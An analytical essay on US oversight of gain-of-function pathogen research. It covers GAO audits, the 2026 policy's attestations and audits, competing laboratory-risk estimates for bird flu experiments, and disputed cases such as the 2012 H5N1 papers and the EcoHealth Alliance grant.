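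The sample would have to be large. If the outside scientists checked 100 proposals drawn from several years and found none that belonged in review, the true share could still be as high as 3 percent, because at that rate a sample of 100 would include no such proposals about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). In a year with 250 projects, 3 percent is seven or eight missed cases, more than NIH referred in the whole period. If the scientists checked 300 proposals and found none, the upper limit would fall to about 1 percent.

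The agencies already have some of the relevant data. The 2012 policy required them to report twice a year to the president's homeland security adviser. According to GAO, the reports covered the number of projects using a listed agent, how many of those could be expected to produce one of the seven outcomes, how many met the definition of DURC, and what safeguards applied. Publishing those counts would show how many of the 200 to 300 remain after each stage. The counts would not settle the matter for enhanced pathogens, and they would leave out ideas that researchers dropped before writing them down.

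### GAO's five elements

GAO has a standard checklist for overseeing activities in which accidents are rare but very damaging, and has applied it to nuclear safety, oil and gas, and laboratories. Under the checklist, an overseer should be able to perform reviews, be transparent, have technical expertise, be independent of those it oversees and have the authority to enforce its requirements. In its 2023 audit, GAO found that the 2017 framework fell short on the ability to perform reviews and on transparency.

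HHS's reviewing fell short because it depended on what the agencies referred. GAO could not judge the reviewers' expertise because HHS did not disclose who they were. The framework listed the disciplines the review group should cover, including biosafety, law and ethics, but did not identify the members' qualifications. The group's chair assured GAO that the members were HHS officials with suitable expertise, and CDC officials confirmed that their select agent program took part.

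GAO recorded no shortcoming on independence, which seems generous. It described the institute's two-stage screening and the use of internal committees, but those committees belonged to organizations that funded or conducted the research. A committee inside the funding institute is separate from the applicant and the individual program officer, but not from the institute, which needs projects for its own programs.

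The finding on enforcement has little evidence behind it. GAO checked the two bird flu awards and found that NIH had added conditions, such as extra reporting, in line with the group's recommendations. Neither case shows what NIH would do if the group advised against a project that the institute wanted.

GAO focused mostly on secrecy. HHS did not disclose who sat on the review group or how the group applied its criteria to a proposal. The group's chair said that confidentiality protected members' privacy and the integrity of the process. HHS officials added that agency staff had faced threats to their safety because people believed they were involved in gain-of-function research. Officials also wanted to protect researchers' intellectual property and let reviewers criticize proposals candidly.

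The threats are a good reason to withhold names, but not to withhold the group's mix of professions or how it judges a laboratory's safety record, which is the kind of information GAO asked for. NIH already publishes the selection criteria for its ordinary grant reviewers. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation and had not carried it out as of December 2025.

GAO's second audit, published in January 2026, applied only the transparency element to a wider range of pathogen research. ASPR's website describes the four referred projects in general terms, including how the group considered their risks. But the agencies did not publish the outcomes of their DURC reviews, the safeguards they required or the number of projects involved, although they gave this information to other parts of the government. FDA officials told GAO they did not publish because nobody required them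 to, while ASPR and CDC officials supported releasing totals, including how many proposals the agencies had turned down because of risk. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendation to publish more, but said it would ensure transparency once the government had replaced the 2024 policy.

The government has been stricter about disclosure with universities than with the HHS group that reviewed the most dangerous projects, whose membership was not public. Since June 2025, NIH has expected institutions that it funds for genetic engineering research to post the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings online, and NIH publishes the committees' rosters.

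### Signatures, audits and one federal panel

The 2026 policy answers several of GAO's criticisms. It creates an *independent third-party review body* instead of a separate group in each department. FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, describes this body as a single board serving all federal agencies. Its members must be officials and outside experts in fields from molecular biology to law enforcement, with no conflicts of interest. The body must provide their names, though the policy does not specify whether the public will see them. It must also publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

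"Independent" and "third-party" overstate the panel's distance from the funding agencies. The agencies set it up, and some of their officials may sit on it. It also writes its own charter and review criteria. Still, a panel that serves every agency has less reason to favor one agency's projects than a committee inside NIH's infectious-disease institute did. If the panel publishes its members' names, it will have to protect them from the threats that HHS officials described.

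The signed attestations move much of the responsibility back to the researcher and the university. A university official certifies, under penalty of law, that each application is accurate. The funding agency checks the attestations on proposals it is considering funding and passes them to the panel and the White House budget office. Universities must also report any potentially dangerous gain-of-function research they carry out with non-federal money. In 2023 White House officials could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced pathogens was privately funded, so these reports should fill part of that gap. Institutions with no federal funding are only strongly encouraged to follow similar procedures, and warned that failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for it.

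A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. Compliance also counts as material to payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Under the policy, even a researcher who has not lied can face similar penalties for failing to recognize and report dangerous results that nobody anticipated.

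*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, notes that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording could make matters more confusing. Researchers could also fill the panel's schedule by flagging harmless projects to be safe.

To catch people who make the opposite choice, the panel may audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. If it audits a share *a* of them and spots a false one with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* false attestations is

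P = 1 − (1 − a × d)^n

If the panel audits a quarter of attestations and finds every error in them, it has a 25 percent chance of catching a single false attestation. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 percent, if there are three, and 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 percent, if there are five. These are the best results the policy allows, because it caps audits at 25 percent and does not require any. The other rows of the table show how quickly these chances fall.

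| Audit | One false attestation | At least one of three | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% audited, every error found | 25% | 58% | 76% |
| 25% audited, half of errors found | 13% | 33% | 49% |
| 10% audited, every error found | 10% | 27% | 41% |

The audits are therefore much better at detecting a university that repeatedly signs false attestations than at stopping a particular project. Even in the best case, three out of four false attestations go unaudited, and one dangerous project may be enough to cause a disaster. The policy also does not require the panel to finish an audit before the experiments begin. The audits may work better as a deterrent, since a one-in-four chance of losing up to five years of federal funding should discourage most people from lying. That risk does not stop researchers who sincerely believe their work is safe, though it does make them flag more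 of it.

The panel will probably audit far fewer than a quarter of the negative attestations, because it also has to review proposals. If the agencies received 10,000 attestations a year (an invented number), auditing a quarter would mean 2,500 audits, or about ten every working day. The panel could use its time better by checking every project with the most dangerous pathogens and a small random sample of the rest. If the old DURC list is any guide, the dangerous-pathogen group at NIH would number only a few hundred a year. The policy mentions only random audits, though the funding agencies could do the targeted checks themselves.

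All of this depends on a panel that may not exist yet. The policy gave the agencies 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to establish it. Searches found no announcement of the panel, though the agencies could have set it up without one. Any delay matters to researchers because, under NIH's July notice, the funding suspension lasts until the agencies have published their guidance and the review mechanisms are in place. Until then, NIH cannot send the virologist's proposal through the new process.

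## How risks and benefits are weighed

The new federal panel has to write its own review criteria, whereas earlier reviewers received theirs ready-made. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) set eight, and the HHS group had to recommend against any project that did not meet all of them:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
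3. The potential risks, compared with the potential benefits to society, are justified.
4. No feasible and equally effective method would answer the same question at less risk.
5. The researcher and institution can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
6. The researchers will communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding lets the government and the institution manage the risks throughout the project.
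8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The U.S. government's 2024 guidance kept every criterion except the second, which was presumably meant to stop researchers from creating a danger that nature was unlikely to produce.

Most of these are conditions that a project either meets or doesn't. Only the third requires reviewers to weigh benefit against harm, and it sets no unit, threshold or rate for trading one against the other. Reviewers had to decide for themselves whether a 1-in-a-million chance of a pandemic is acceptable, or how many expected deaths a better flu forecast is worth. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about a project, both apply the rule correctly, and still vote differently.

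The 2024 guidance acknowledges that risks and benefits "are not always easily quantified in ways that are comparable". It lets reviewers use phrases such as "less likely" and "with great difficulty" in place of numbers, and relies on a group of people with varied backgrounds to expose one another's biases. It also suggests questions, such as who would bear the risks, who would benefit and how soon. The questions are sensible, but the guidance does not say which answers should stop a project.

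The fourth criterion is more definite but weaker than it looks. In the invented vaccine experiment, a safer method would yield a vaccine three-quarters as effective. The existence of that method made the experiment a net harm, but the method would not count under the fourth criterion because it is not equally effective. The criterion also depends on the question being asked, which the researcher chooses. If the question is whether a certain virus can become transmissible between mammals, the only way to answer it conclusively is to make a version that is, so no safer method would qualify.

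### Two estimates from one accident record

A few weeks after the 2014 funding pause began, Lipsitch and Inglesby tried to quantify the danger of making bird flu viruses that could spread between people in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus, the chance that this infection spreads worldwide, and the number of people the resulting pandemic would kill.

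For the first step, they used CDC's record of accidents in laboratories that handle select agents. It showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. For the second, various models gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infection with a transmissible flu virus would escape control. For the third, they assumed that the virus would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's 7 billion people, the same share as in past flu pandemics, and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. Sixty percent is the death rate among known human cases of H5N1 bird flu.

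chance of a pandemic = 0.2% × (5% to 60%) ≈ 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year

deaths in a pandemic = 7 billion × (24% to 38%) × (1% to 60%) ≈ 17 million to 1.6 billion

They estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (The paper prints the range of pandemic deaths as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but its inputs imply a low end of about 17 million, which is also the figure needed to reach 2,000.) Accident data from NIH's own infectious-disease laboratories gave a higher estimate, of 10,000 to more than 10 million deaths per full-time worker-year.

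Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed ways it could be wrong. Most of this work happens in laboratories with more protection than level 3 requires, and a virus that spreads between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research, may not spread between humans. But the accident rate divides infections at level 3 by laboratory-years at every level, which makes level 3 look safer than it is.

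Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam whose group had made one of the ferret-transmissible bird flu viruses, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, published in January 2015. He started from the same CDC record but reached a very different number. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the rate of viral infections below 1 in 70,000 worker-years. He then lowered that rate to account for each safeguard in his laboratory, to which ten people had access. He concluded that an infection that spread beyond the worker would happen "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years".

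Converting both estimates to a laboratory-year with ten workers shows where they part.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 1 in 511 | Below 1 in 7,000 | 14-fold |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | No adjustment | Divides by 10 | 10-fold |
| Vaccinated staff | No adjustment | Multiplies by 0.35 | 3-fold |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | Multiplies by 0.2 | 5-fold |
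| Infected worker sheds less virus | No adjustment | Divides by 100 | 100-fold |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | Divides by 100 | 100-fold |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No adjustment | Divides by 2 | 2-fold |
| All steps together | | | About 40 million-fold |

Fouchier thought the death toll in the earlier paper was unrealistic but gave none of his own. Multiplying his probability by the deaths in that paper's worst pandemic gives at most about 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year. If he is right, almost any benefit would justify the work, but it is hard to imagine a benefit large enough if Lipsitch and Inglesby are right.

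The first row matters less than it seems. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, pointed out that a record with no infections is consistent with any rate from zero to three divided by the number of laboratory-years. Here the upper limit is 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 percent, not far below the 0.2 percent they had started with. They also noted that workers had caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in several other countries, and that laboratories underreport infections.

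Fouchier admitted that nobody knew how much the sealed cabinets, training and paired work reduced infections, but assumed a factor of at least 10. Lipsitch and Inglesby called this figure arbitrary. They agreed that some allowance for the safeguards was reasonable, but added that in three recent accidents at CDC, staff had taken material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless. The first laboratory's safeguards could not protect people in the laboratory that received the material. The allowance for vaccines and drugs partly double-counts their protection, because many of the workers whose data produced the original accident rate already had it.

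The two factors of 100 account for more than half of the gap, measured in powers of ten. From clinical data, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times. The larger problem is that quarantine and prompt treatment work only if somebody notices the infection. Suppose, for illustration, that one infection in ten goes unnoticed. The two safeguards together then cut the risk by a factor of about 10, instead of 10,000, because neither stops the unnoticed tenth. That change alone moves Fouchier's estimate from once in 33 billion years to once in 33 million. With the worst pandemic in the earlier paper, the expected toll rises from 0.05 deaths per laboratory-year to nearly 50.

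So the lower estimate looks much too low. The higher one may also be wrong, since it ignores precautions that Fouchier's laboratory had. Its range for deaths is also wide, with the top nearly a hundred times the bottom, and some of that uncertainty is unlikely to shrink. Fouchier noted that none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had died, but there were only six, and Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that this result would be consistent with a true death rate of up to 46 percent.

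### The Gryphon assessment

NIH paid for a more thorough attempt, Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016). The contract was worth $1.1 million, according to *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease center. The assessment has four parts, covering accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and benefits. Gryphon presented its findings to the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB) in January 2016, and the board's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016) includes the firm's slides and those of several critics.

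Gryphon analyzed accidents with fault trees, which break each one down into the separate failures that have to coincide. A second model simulated an infection's spread from person to person until it died out or escaped local control, and a third estimated the worldwide toll. The team interviewed laboratory workers to fill gaps in the literature.

Most of the results are relative. They compare a modified virus with its natural strain and leave open how dangerous either one is. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, quotes the reason. There was very little data on how often people make mistakes in biology laboratories, but they presumably overfill a tube equally often whatever the tube contains. If *a* is the unknown rate of infection, *s* the chance that an infection starts a pandemic and *d* the resulting deaths, then

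relative risk = (a × s₁ × d₁) ÷ (a × s₀ × d₀) = (s₁ × d₁) ÷ (s₀ × d₀)

where 1 marks the modified virus and 0 the natural one. The unknown rate cancels out, and with it the first thing that Fouchier and his critics disagreed about. (The formula is simplified: Gryphon did find that one change, better growth in the laboratory, could affect *a* itself.) Natural strains also made a useful baseline because many of the safer alternatives use them.

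Expressing risk as a ratio was a reasonable response to missing data, but reviewers cannot weigh a ratio against a benefit because it doesn't give the absolute size of the risk. A risk ten times as large as a negligible one may still be negligible.

The ratios were more useful for comparing experiments with one another. According to Gryphon's slides, a flu virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of the people it infected would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain yet identified. Every other combination of traits Gryphon studied posed less risk than the 1918 flu. For bird flu, greater transmissibility between people was the only change that raised the risk. The same change could significantly raise the risk from the SARS and MERS viruses, though not above that of the 1918 strain. Most of the other changes Gryphon examined mattered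 far less, or mattered only in some countries.

The research with the strongest practical case was mostly different from the research that could start a pandemic, and an average over all gain-of-function research would have hidden this. Gryphon found that experiments to make flu viruses grow better were uniquely important for producing enough vaccine, and that studies of resistance to drugs in development were critical for getting those drugs approved. Experiments on transmissibility in animal flu viruses informed decisions about which vaccines to prepare, but other kinds of data contributed more.

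Gryphon estimated that the risk from deliberate harm would match the risk from accidents if someone covertly infected a member of the public only once every 50 to 200 years. A covert infection would be more dangerous than a laboratory accident because laboratory workers are under health surveillance and the public is not. Gryphon concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety. It saw little remaining danger in publishing more about flu, because the methods were already in print.

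Inglesby, one of the invited critics, objected that new work would produce new information. He also thought the scope was too broad, because including routine work on seasonal flu made the whole field look safer and more useful than the few experiments in dispute. Most of the people interviewed about benefits either favored the research or worked at institutions that supported it. Gryphon judged risks over five years but put no time limit on benefits. Inglesby was especially troubled by the use of the 1918 flu pandemic as a yardstick, since Gryphon's own report estimated that a similar virus could kill 80 million people, and a pandemic half as bad would still be a catastrophe.

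Others thought Gryphon had exaggerated the danger. Fouchier complained that it ignored the extra safeguards in laboratories like his. Daniel Jernigan, who headed CDC's influenza division, said the theoretical risk of an accident seemed to count for more than the real toll of seasonal flu. Kanta Subbarao, a virologist at NIH, said the assessment understated the risk of *not* doing research that public health needs. Stephen Eubank, a modeler at Virginia Tech, warned against multiplying averages as if the steps were independent. Fouchier made this error in his calculation, as unnoticed infections show.

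Klotz, a fellow at an arms control center in Washington, wanted the absolute number that Gryphon had mostly avoided. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories, most of them studying seasonal flu, over 20 years. It then assumed that three had gone unreported, which he regarded as a guess and probably a low one. He took it anyway, lowered it to the rate for a laboratory as careful as those that handle SARS, and applied Gryphon's 0.4 percent chance that an infection starts a pandemic. He assumed that a mammal-adapted bird flu would infect a quarter of the world and kill 5 percent of those infected, or about 90 million people:

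(3 ÷ 2,000) × 0.03 × 0.004 × 90 million ≈ 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year

Gryphon's estimate of 16 deaths a year is less than a hundredth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure and several hundred times the highest that Fouchier's probability would allow. Klotz thought it could be 50 times too low, because Gryphon had included a local outbreak as an intermediate step, which he considered unnecessary. The estimate can sound reassuring when expressed as one pandemic in about 5.6 million laboratory-years. Klotz preferred to count deaths, and observed that no board overseeing research on human subjects would approve a study expected to kill 16 people a year. His comparison provides a threshold, which the official criteria lack, although such boards judge risks to volunteers in a study, not a tiny chance of killing millions of strangers.

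### Why benefits are harder to credit

Ten years later, the benefits were still in dispute. For its January 2026 review, GAO interviewed eight experts in biosafety, biosecurity and biomedicine. Seven said that research on enhanced pathogens had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. The experts split four to four on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. GAO chose them for their range of views, so these counts don't show how common each view is among experts generally. The literature GAO examined adds little hard evidence. Of the 11 publications it found relevant, seven were commentaries and only two were research articles.

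Supporters and critics disagree partly over what it means for a study to "lead to" a vaccine. Supporters told GAO that such studies add to the knowledge that vaccine developers later draw on. Some critics count a benefit only if a product came directly from the experiment, and one 2023 article that GAO reviewed found no approved product that met this standard. The critics' standard would exclude much useful basic science. The supporters' standard is too broad, because almost any study of a virus adds to what is known about it.

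The evidence of past harm is just as limited. None of GAO's sources identified an outbreak that had definitively come from this research, although one expert believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that COVID-19 had. Yet seven of the eight experts agreed that the research carries risks. Showing a risk requires only a plausible route from the laboratory to the public, and a more transmissible virus would clearly spread further if it escaped. Benefits are harder to show, because a vaccine depends on hundreds of studies and nobody can test whether it would have been developed without a particular one.

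Even a study that did contribute may not have been necessary. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued in 2014 that the money for a risky experiment could always pay for safer virology, better surveillance or work on a vaccine instead. Only the experiment's extra benefit over those uses should count. The safer projects may also bring unforeseen benefits, so the common defense that basic research brings them is not a reason to choose the risky experiment.

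Surveillance is a good test because CDC had used the results. Jernigan told the board that an inventory of worrying genetic changes, based partly on gain-of-function studies, had been critical in investigating bird flu cases in Cambodia and in assessing a new strain, H7N9. Lipsitch and Inglesby had questioned both examples a year earlier, in their reply to Fouchier. They argued that using the information does not show that it improved decisions, since nobody knew whether the flagged strains were more dangerous. Lipsitch wrote in Scientific American in 2015 that methods for predicting pandemic risk had never identified a dangerous strain before it caused a pandemic. The virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic lacked one well-known warning sign.

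If ferrets are a poor guide to how flu spreads in people, the experiments have smaller benefits as well as smaller risks. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that only a quarter of the viruses that become transmissible in ferrets are dangerous to people. The accident risk is then a quarter of what it would be if all of them were, which may still be very high, but a health agency that relies on the ferret results will prepare for the wrong strain three times out of four. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, found a closer link than this example assumes, which raises both the benefits and the risks. Across 240 estimates, transmission in ferrets explained 66 percent of the variation among flu subtypes in how well they spread between people.

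Reviewers can be too strict about which benefits they count. They count a small chance of a pandemic as a risk, so they should also count a small chance of a better vaccine as a benefit. If an experiment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of speeding up a vaccine enough to save 200,000 lives (both numbers invented), its expected benefit is 200 lives saved, even though 999 in 1,000 such experiments would lead to nothing GAO's experts could point to.

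Reviewers could also ask how large the benefit would have to be to offset the risk. Fouchier observed that natural flu pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years. If each killed a million people, the average would be about 33,000 deaths a year. At Klotz's estimate of 16 deaths per laboratory-year, a year's research would offset its risk by reducing one year's pandemic deaths by 0.05 percent. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, it would have to reduce them by 6 percent, or by 0.2 percent in each of the next 30 years. At their highest estimate, preventing every natural flu pandemic for 30 years would not be enough. Reviewers may find it easier to judge whether a 6 percent reduction is believable than whether benefits "justify" risks.

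### From weighing to classifying

The 2026 policy makes much of this weighing unnecessary in principle. Under the 2017 framework, reviewers could accept a dangerous experiment if its benefits were large enough and its safeguards good enough. The federal panel now checks that a project "does not meet the definition" of dangerous gain-of-function research. A risk mitigation plan must now change the experiment so that it stays outside the banned class, and it cannot be used to make banned work acceptable.

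Seven outcomes now define the banned class. In 2017, nearly the same seven were only a reason for "extra care" in the review. Disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine was one of them, but in 2017 it applied only to work "without clinical or agricultural justification". The 2026 list drops that qualification.

Something similar returns in the footnote that has reviewers weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures when they classify it, but they still have no rule for how much benefit offsets a given risk. The footnote counts only countermeasures as a benefit, not knowledge alone. Seven of GAO's eight experts agreed that the research had advanced knowledge, while the eight split evenly on countermeasures. The policy has no equivalent of the old fourth criterion on safer alternatives, though the panel could add one.

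The policy also retains a risk-benefit test for expedited reviews. Agency heads may ask the panel for one if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks and the work is either needed to respond to a declared emergency or critical to national security. The policy does not explain how agency heads should determine that the benefits exceed the risks before the panel has reviewed the project.

There is a good argument for banning some of this work outright, because a ban is harder to argue around than a case-by-case review. When competent scientists' estimates differ by a factor of 40 million, a review is likely to reflect what the reviewers already believed, and many of the people choosing which projects to review have worked for the agency that wanted to fund them. Klotz argued for a ban on the grounds that nobody knows how deadly an airborne bird flu would be in people, the toll could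 be enormous, and researchers can study transmission without the live virus. Inglesby told the board he would neither fund nor allow such work without a highly compelling case that had been checked with vaccine companies. He thought the companies should say publicly whether they needed the work.

Infectious-disease researchers made the main objections well before the 2026 policy. Subbarao argued that an experiment can raise more concern than others and still be safe to do in a laboratory under closer oversight. Fouchier thought that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, so giving up research on how viruses spread would be a poor way to reduce the danger. His premise is plausible, but it isn't enough by itself to support his conclusion. A particular experiment helps only if it makes a natural pandemic less likely or less deadly, and the evidence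 is weakest on that point.

A stronger objection is that the ban covers more research than the argument for it supports. Klotz and Inglesby worried about viruses that are both highly transmissible and highly virulent, the combination that Gryphon also ranked as the most dangerous. The 2026 definition covers any biological agent and includes outcomes such as resistance to treatment, yet Gryphon found that studies of resistance were critical for getting new antiviral drugs approved. A reviewer might decide that an unapproved drug is not yet a "clinically useful" treatment, so resistance to it doesn't count. Otherwise, the study's funding depends on whether the potential harm is significant and how much weight the reviewer gives to a footnote stating that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products.

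## How consistent the judgments have been

A project's funding can depend on how a reviewer interprets a footnote, and several projects on the public record received two different verdicts. That does not always mean somebody judged badly. Verdicts can differ because reviewers disagree about the same facts under the same rule, because the facts change between verdicts, or because the government changes the rule.

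Judgments are inconsistent in the usual sense only when they differ on the same facts, since a board ought to change its mind when the evidence changes. Reviewers may disagree because they interpret either the evidence or the rule differently, and wording the rule more clearly helps only with disagreements about the rule.

| Case | The differing verdicts | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Withhold details; later, publish revised versions | New facts, then a split vote on the same facts |
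| EcoHealth Alliance grant, from 2016 | Outside the restrictions; critics called it gain-of-function research | Different readings of the same terms |
| Boston University study, 2022 | No duty to tell NIH; an NIH official thought there was | Different readings of the same rule |
| NIH's list of projects, 2025 | Staff cleared some projects; their superior had all of them paused | A new rule, and two views of what the list was for |

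These cases became public because people disagreed about them, so they cannot show how often reviewers disagree. They do show what reviewers disagree about.

### Two bird flu papers

In the fall of 2011, the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB) reviewed two manuscripts about H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. One came from Fouchier's group and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin. NIH had funded both. The experiments were finished, so the board could advise only on publication. In December it recommended leaving out key details. NIH agreed, and *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* recounts.

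On March 30, 2012, the board reversed itself. All 18 voting members favored publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

Much had changed since December, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). At a World Health Organization meeting in February, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified important points, then rewrote their papers. The board also received new field data on the virus and a classified security briefing. Most members now concluded that the mutations in the papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. Kawaoka gave a further reason in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. He believed the board had come to understand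 the work's value for public health because his group had explained how few changes circulating viruses would need.

The members also better understood the drawbacks of withholding the details. Health officials in countries with bird flu might need the information, but there was still no workable way to share it only with them. Some members worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding useful data and would cooperate less on pandemic preparedness.

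The government also released its first DURC policy as the board met. The board took the policy into account, but this rule change explains little because it did not set a new standard for publication.

The reversal was therefore mainly a response to new facts. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because some of the information was secret. The board also never voted on the original manuscripts after getting the new information, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the rewriting and how much from what members had learned since December.

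The 12–6 vote is different because all 18 members had the same manuscript and briefings. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's modified viruses did spread through the air and appeared to be as pathogenic as the strain they came from. This was a disagreement about what the data showed, and more data might have settled it. The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the findings to improve surveillance. The minority replied that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and that attention to laboratory mutations might distract from more important natural ones.

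A two-to-one majority sounds fairly decisive, but it reflects very little agreement between individuals. The chance that two randomly chosen members voted the same way is

(12 × 11 + 6 × 5) ÷ (18 × 17) = 162 ÷ 306 ≈ 53%

which is barely better than a coin toss. A small committee would also have been less predictable than the full board. If chance had picked five of the 18 members to decide, with nobody changing their vote, they would have opposed publication about 18 percent of the time. Five is the minimum size of a university's institutional review entity under the later rules. Most of the projects such committees see are easier than this one, but on a borderline project the verdict could depend on who happens to be a member.

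### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

In May 2016, two NIH officials read a progress report from EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit studying bat coronaviruses. Its partner, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, planned experiments with hybrids of different bat viruses. The officials told EcoHealth that the funding pause then in force might cover these experiments. EcoHealth sent a defense of the work on June 8, and on July 7 NIH's infectious-disease institute decided that the pause did not apply. In 2018, the institute reviewed the grant again under the new 2017 framework and decided that the framework did not apply either.

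This chronology comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). The auditors did not judge whether NIH's two decisions were right because they considered that a scientific question outside their expertise. They recommended that NIH check whether the institute's staff were following their own instruction to refer doubtful cases for further review.

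Democrats on the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic examined the scientific arguments and found the wording of the pause unclear. The pause covered "SARS viruses", and EcoHealth argued that its viruses were only *like* SARS. The Democrats considered this argument reasonable and noted that NIH's institute had seemed unsure too.

They were more critical of the rest of EcoHealth's letter. EcoHealth had written that its main virus had never been shown to infect humans, but elsewhere in the letter it cited a paper whose authors had concluded that the virus and its close relatives could. EcoHealth did not mention that conclusion. It also left out the results of an experiment on another virus it planned to use, which its president, Peter Daszak, had publicly described the year before as "a clear and present danger". The reviewers relied heavily on a letter from an applicant who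 wanted the money, so they may not have seen some of the most relevant facts.

Even with all the facts, reviewers would have had to choose a virus for comparison. In the omitted experiment, a hybrid was less harmful to mice than a SARS strain that scientists had adapted to mice, but more harmful than an otherwise identical virus with a natural SARS component. NIH's institute used the mouse-adapted strain as its baseline because natural SARS does not make mice ill. The Democrats thought NIH's conclusion appeared correct on this basis. With the other baseline, the same experiment would have been a reason to apply the pause. Reviewers cannot apply a rule against "enhanced" viruses consistently unless it specifies the comparison virus.

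The subcommittee's Republican staff reached a much harsher conclusion in *An Evaluation of the Evidence Surrounding EcoHealth Alliance, Inc.'s Research Activities* (2024). They found that EcoHealth had used federal money for gain-of-function research in Wuhan. In 2021 Anthony Fauci, who then led NIH's infectious-disease institute, told the Senate that NIH had never funded such research there.

These statements contradict each other less than they seem to. The Republican staff used the broad definition of gain-of-function research on NIH's website, while Fauci later testified that he had meant only research covered by the 2017 framework. Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director at the time, agreed that one of the Wuhan experiments fit the broad definition but fell outside the framework. The lawyer who questioned Fauci for the Republicans also accepted that the experiment fell outside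 the framework. The staff had good reason to call Fauci's answer misleading to the public, but their argument about the definition does not show that NIH misapplied the framework.

A separate dispute concerned a condition NIH had attached to the grant. If a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments with it and report the result immediately. NIH concluded from EcoHealth's fifth annual report, filed almost two years late, that one experiment had exceeded the limit. EcoHealth disagreed, arguing that the difference in growth was temporary, the measurements were imprecise and the sample was too small.

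In the same experiment, five of the seven mice infected with the parent virus survived, compared with two of the eight infected with one hybrid. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, testified that a statistical test should confirm that the hybrid was more virulent. But with so few animals, the difference falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If the two viruses were equally deadly, chance would produce a difference at least this extreme about 13 percent of the time (by Fisher's exact test). EcoHealth was therefore right that the sample was small, but that was not a good reason for not reporting the result. The reporting condition concerned viral growth rather than deaths, and it was meant to let NIH decide what a surprising result meant, without requiring statistical proof first.

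In 2025 HHS barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak*, which mentions several violations of the grant's requirements. A grantee can break a grant's terms even when NIH has classified the research correctly, so the penalty does not settle whether NIH did so here.

Internal emails give some idea of how NIH's institute reached its 2016 decision. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know obtained them through a lawsuit and described them in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. The official in charge of the grant sent a summary to more than a dozen colleagues and asked whether they had any concerns. After a reminder, a senior member wrote to the whole group that she had no further comments. Several others then replied that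 they had no concerns. One of them later asked whether the Wuhan laboratory needed separate approval. A colleague suggested that it probably did not, and the group did not check with CDC.

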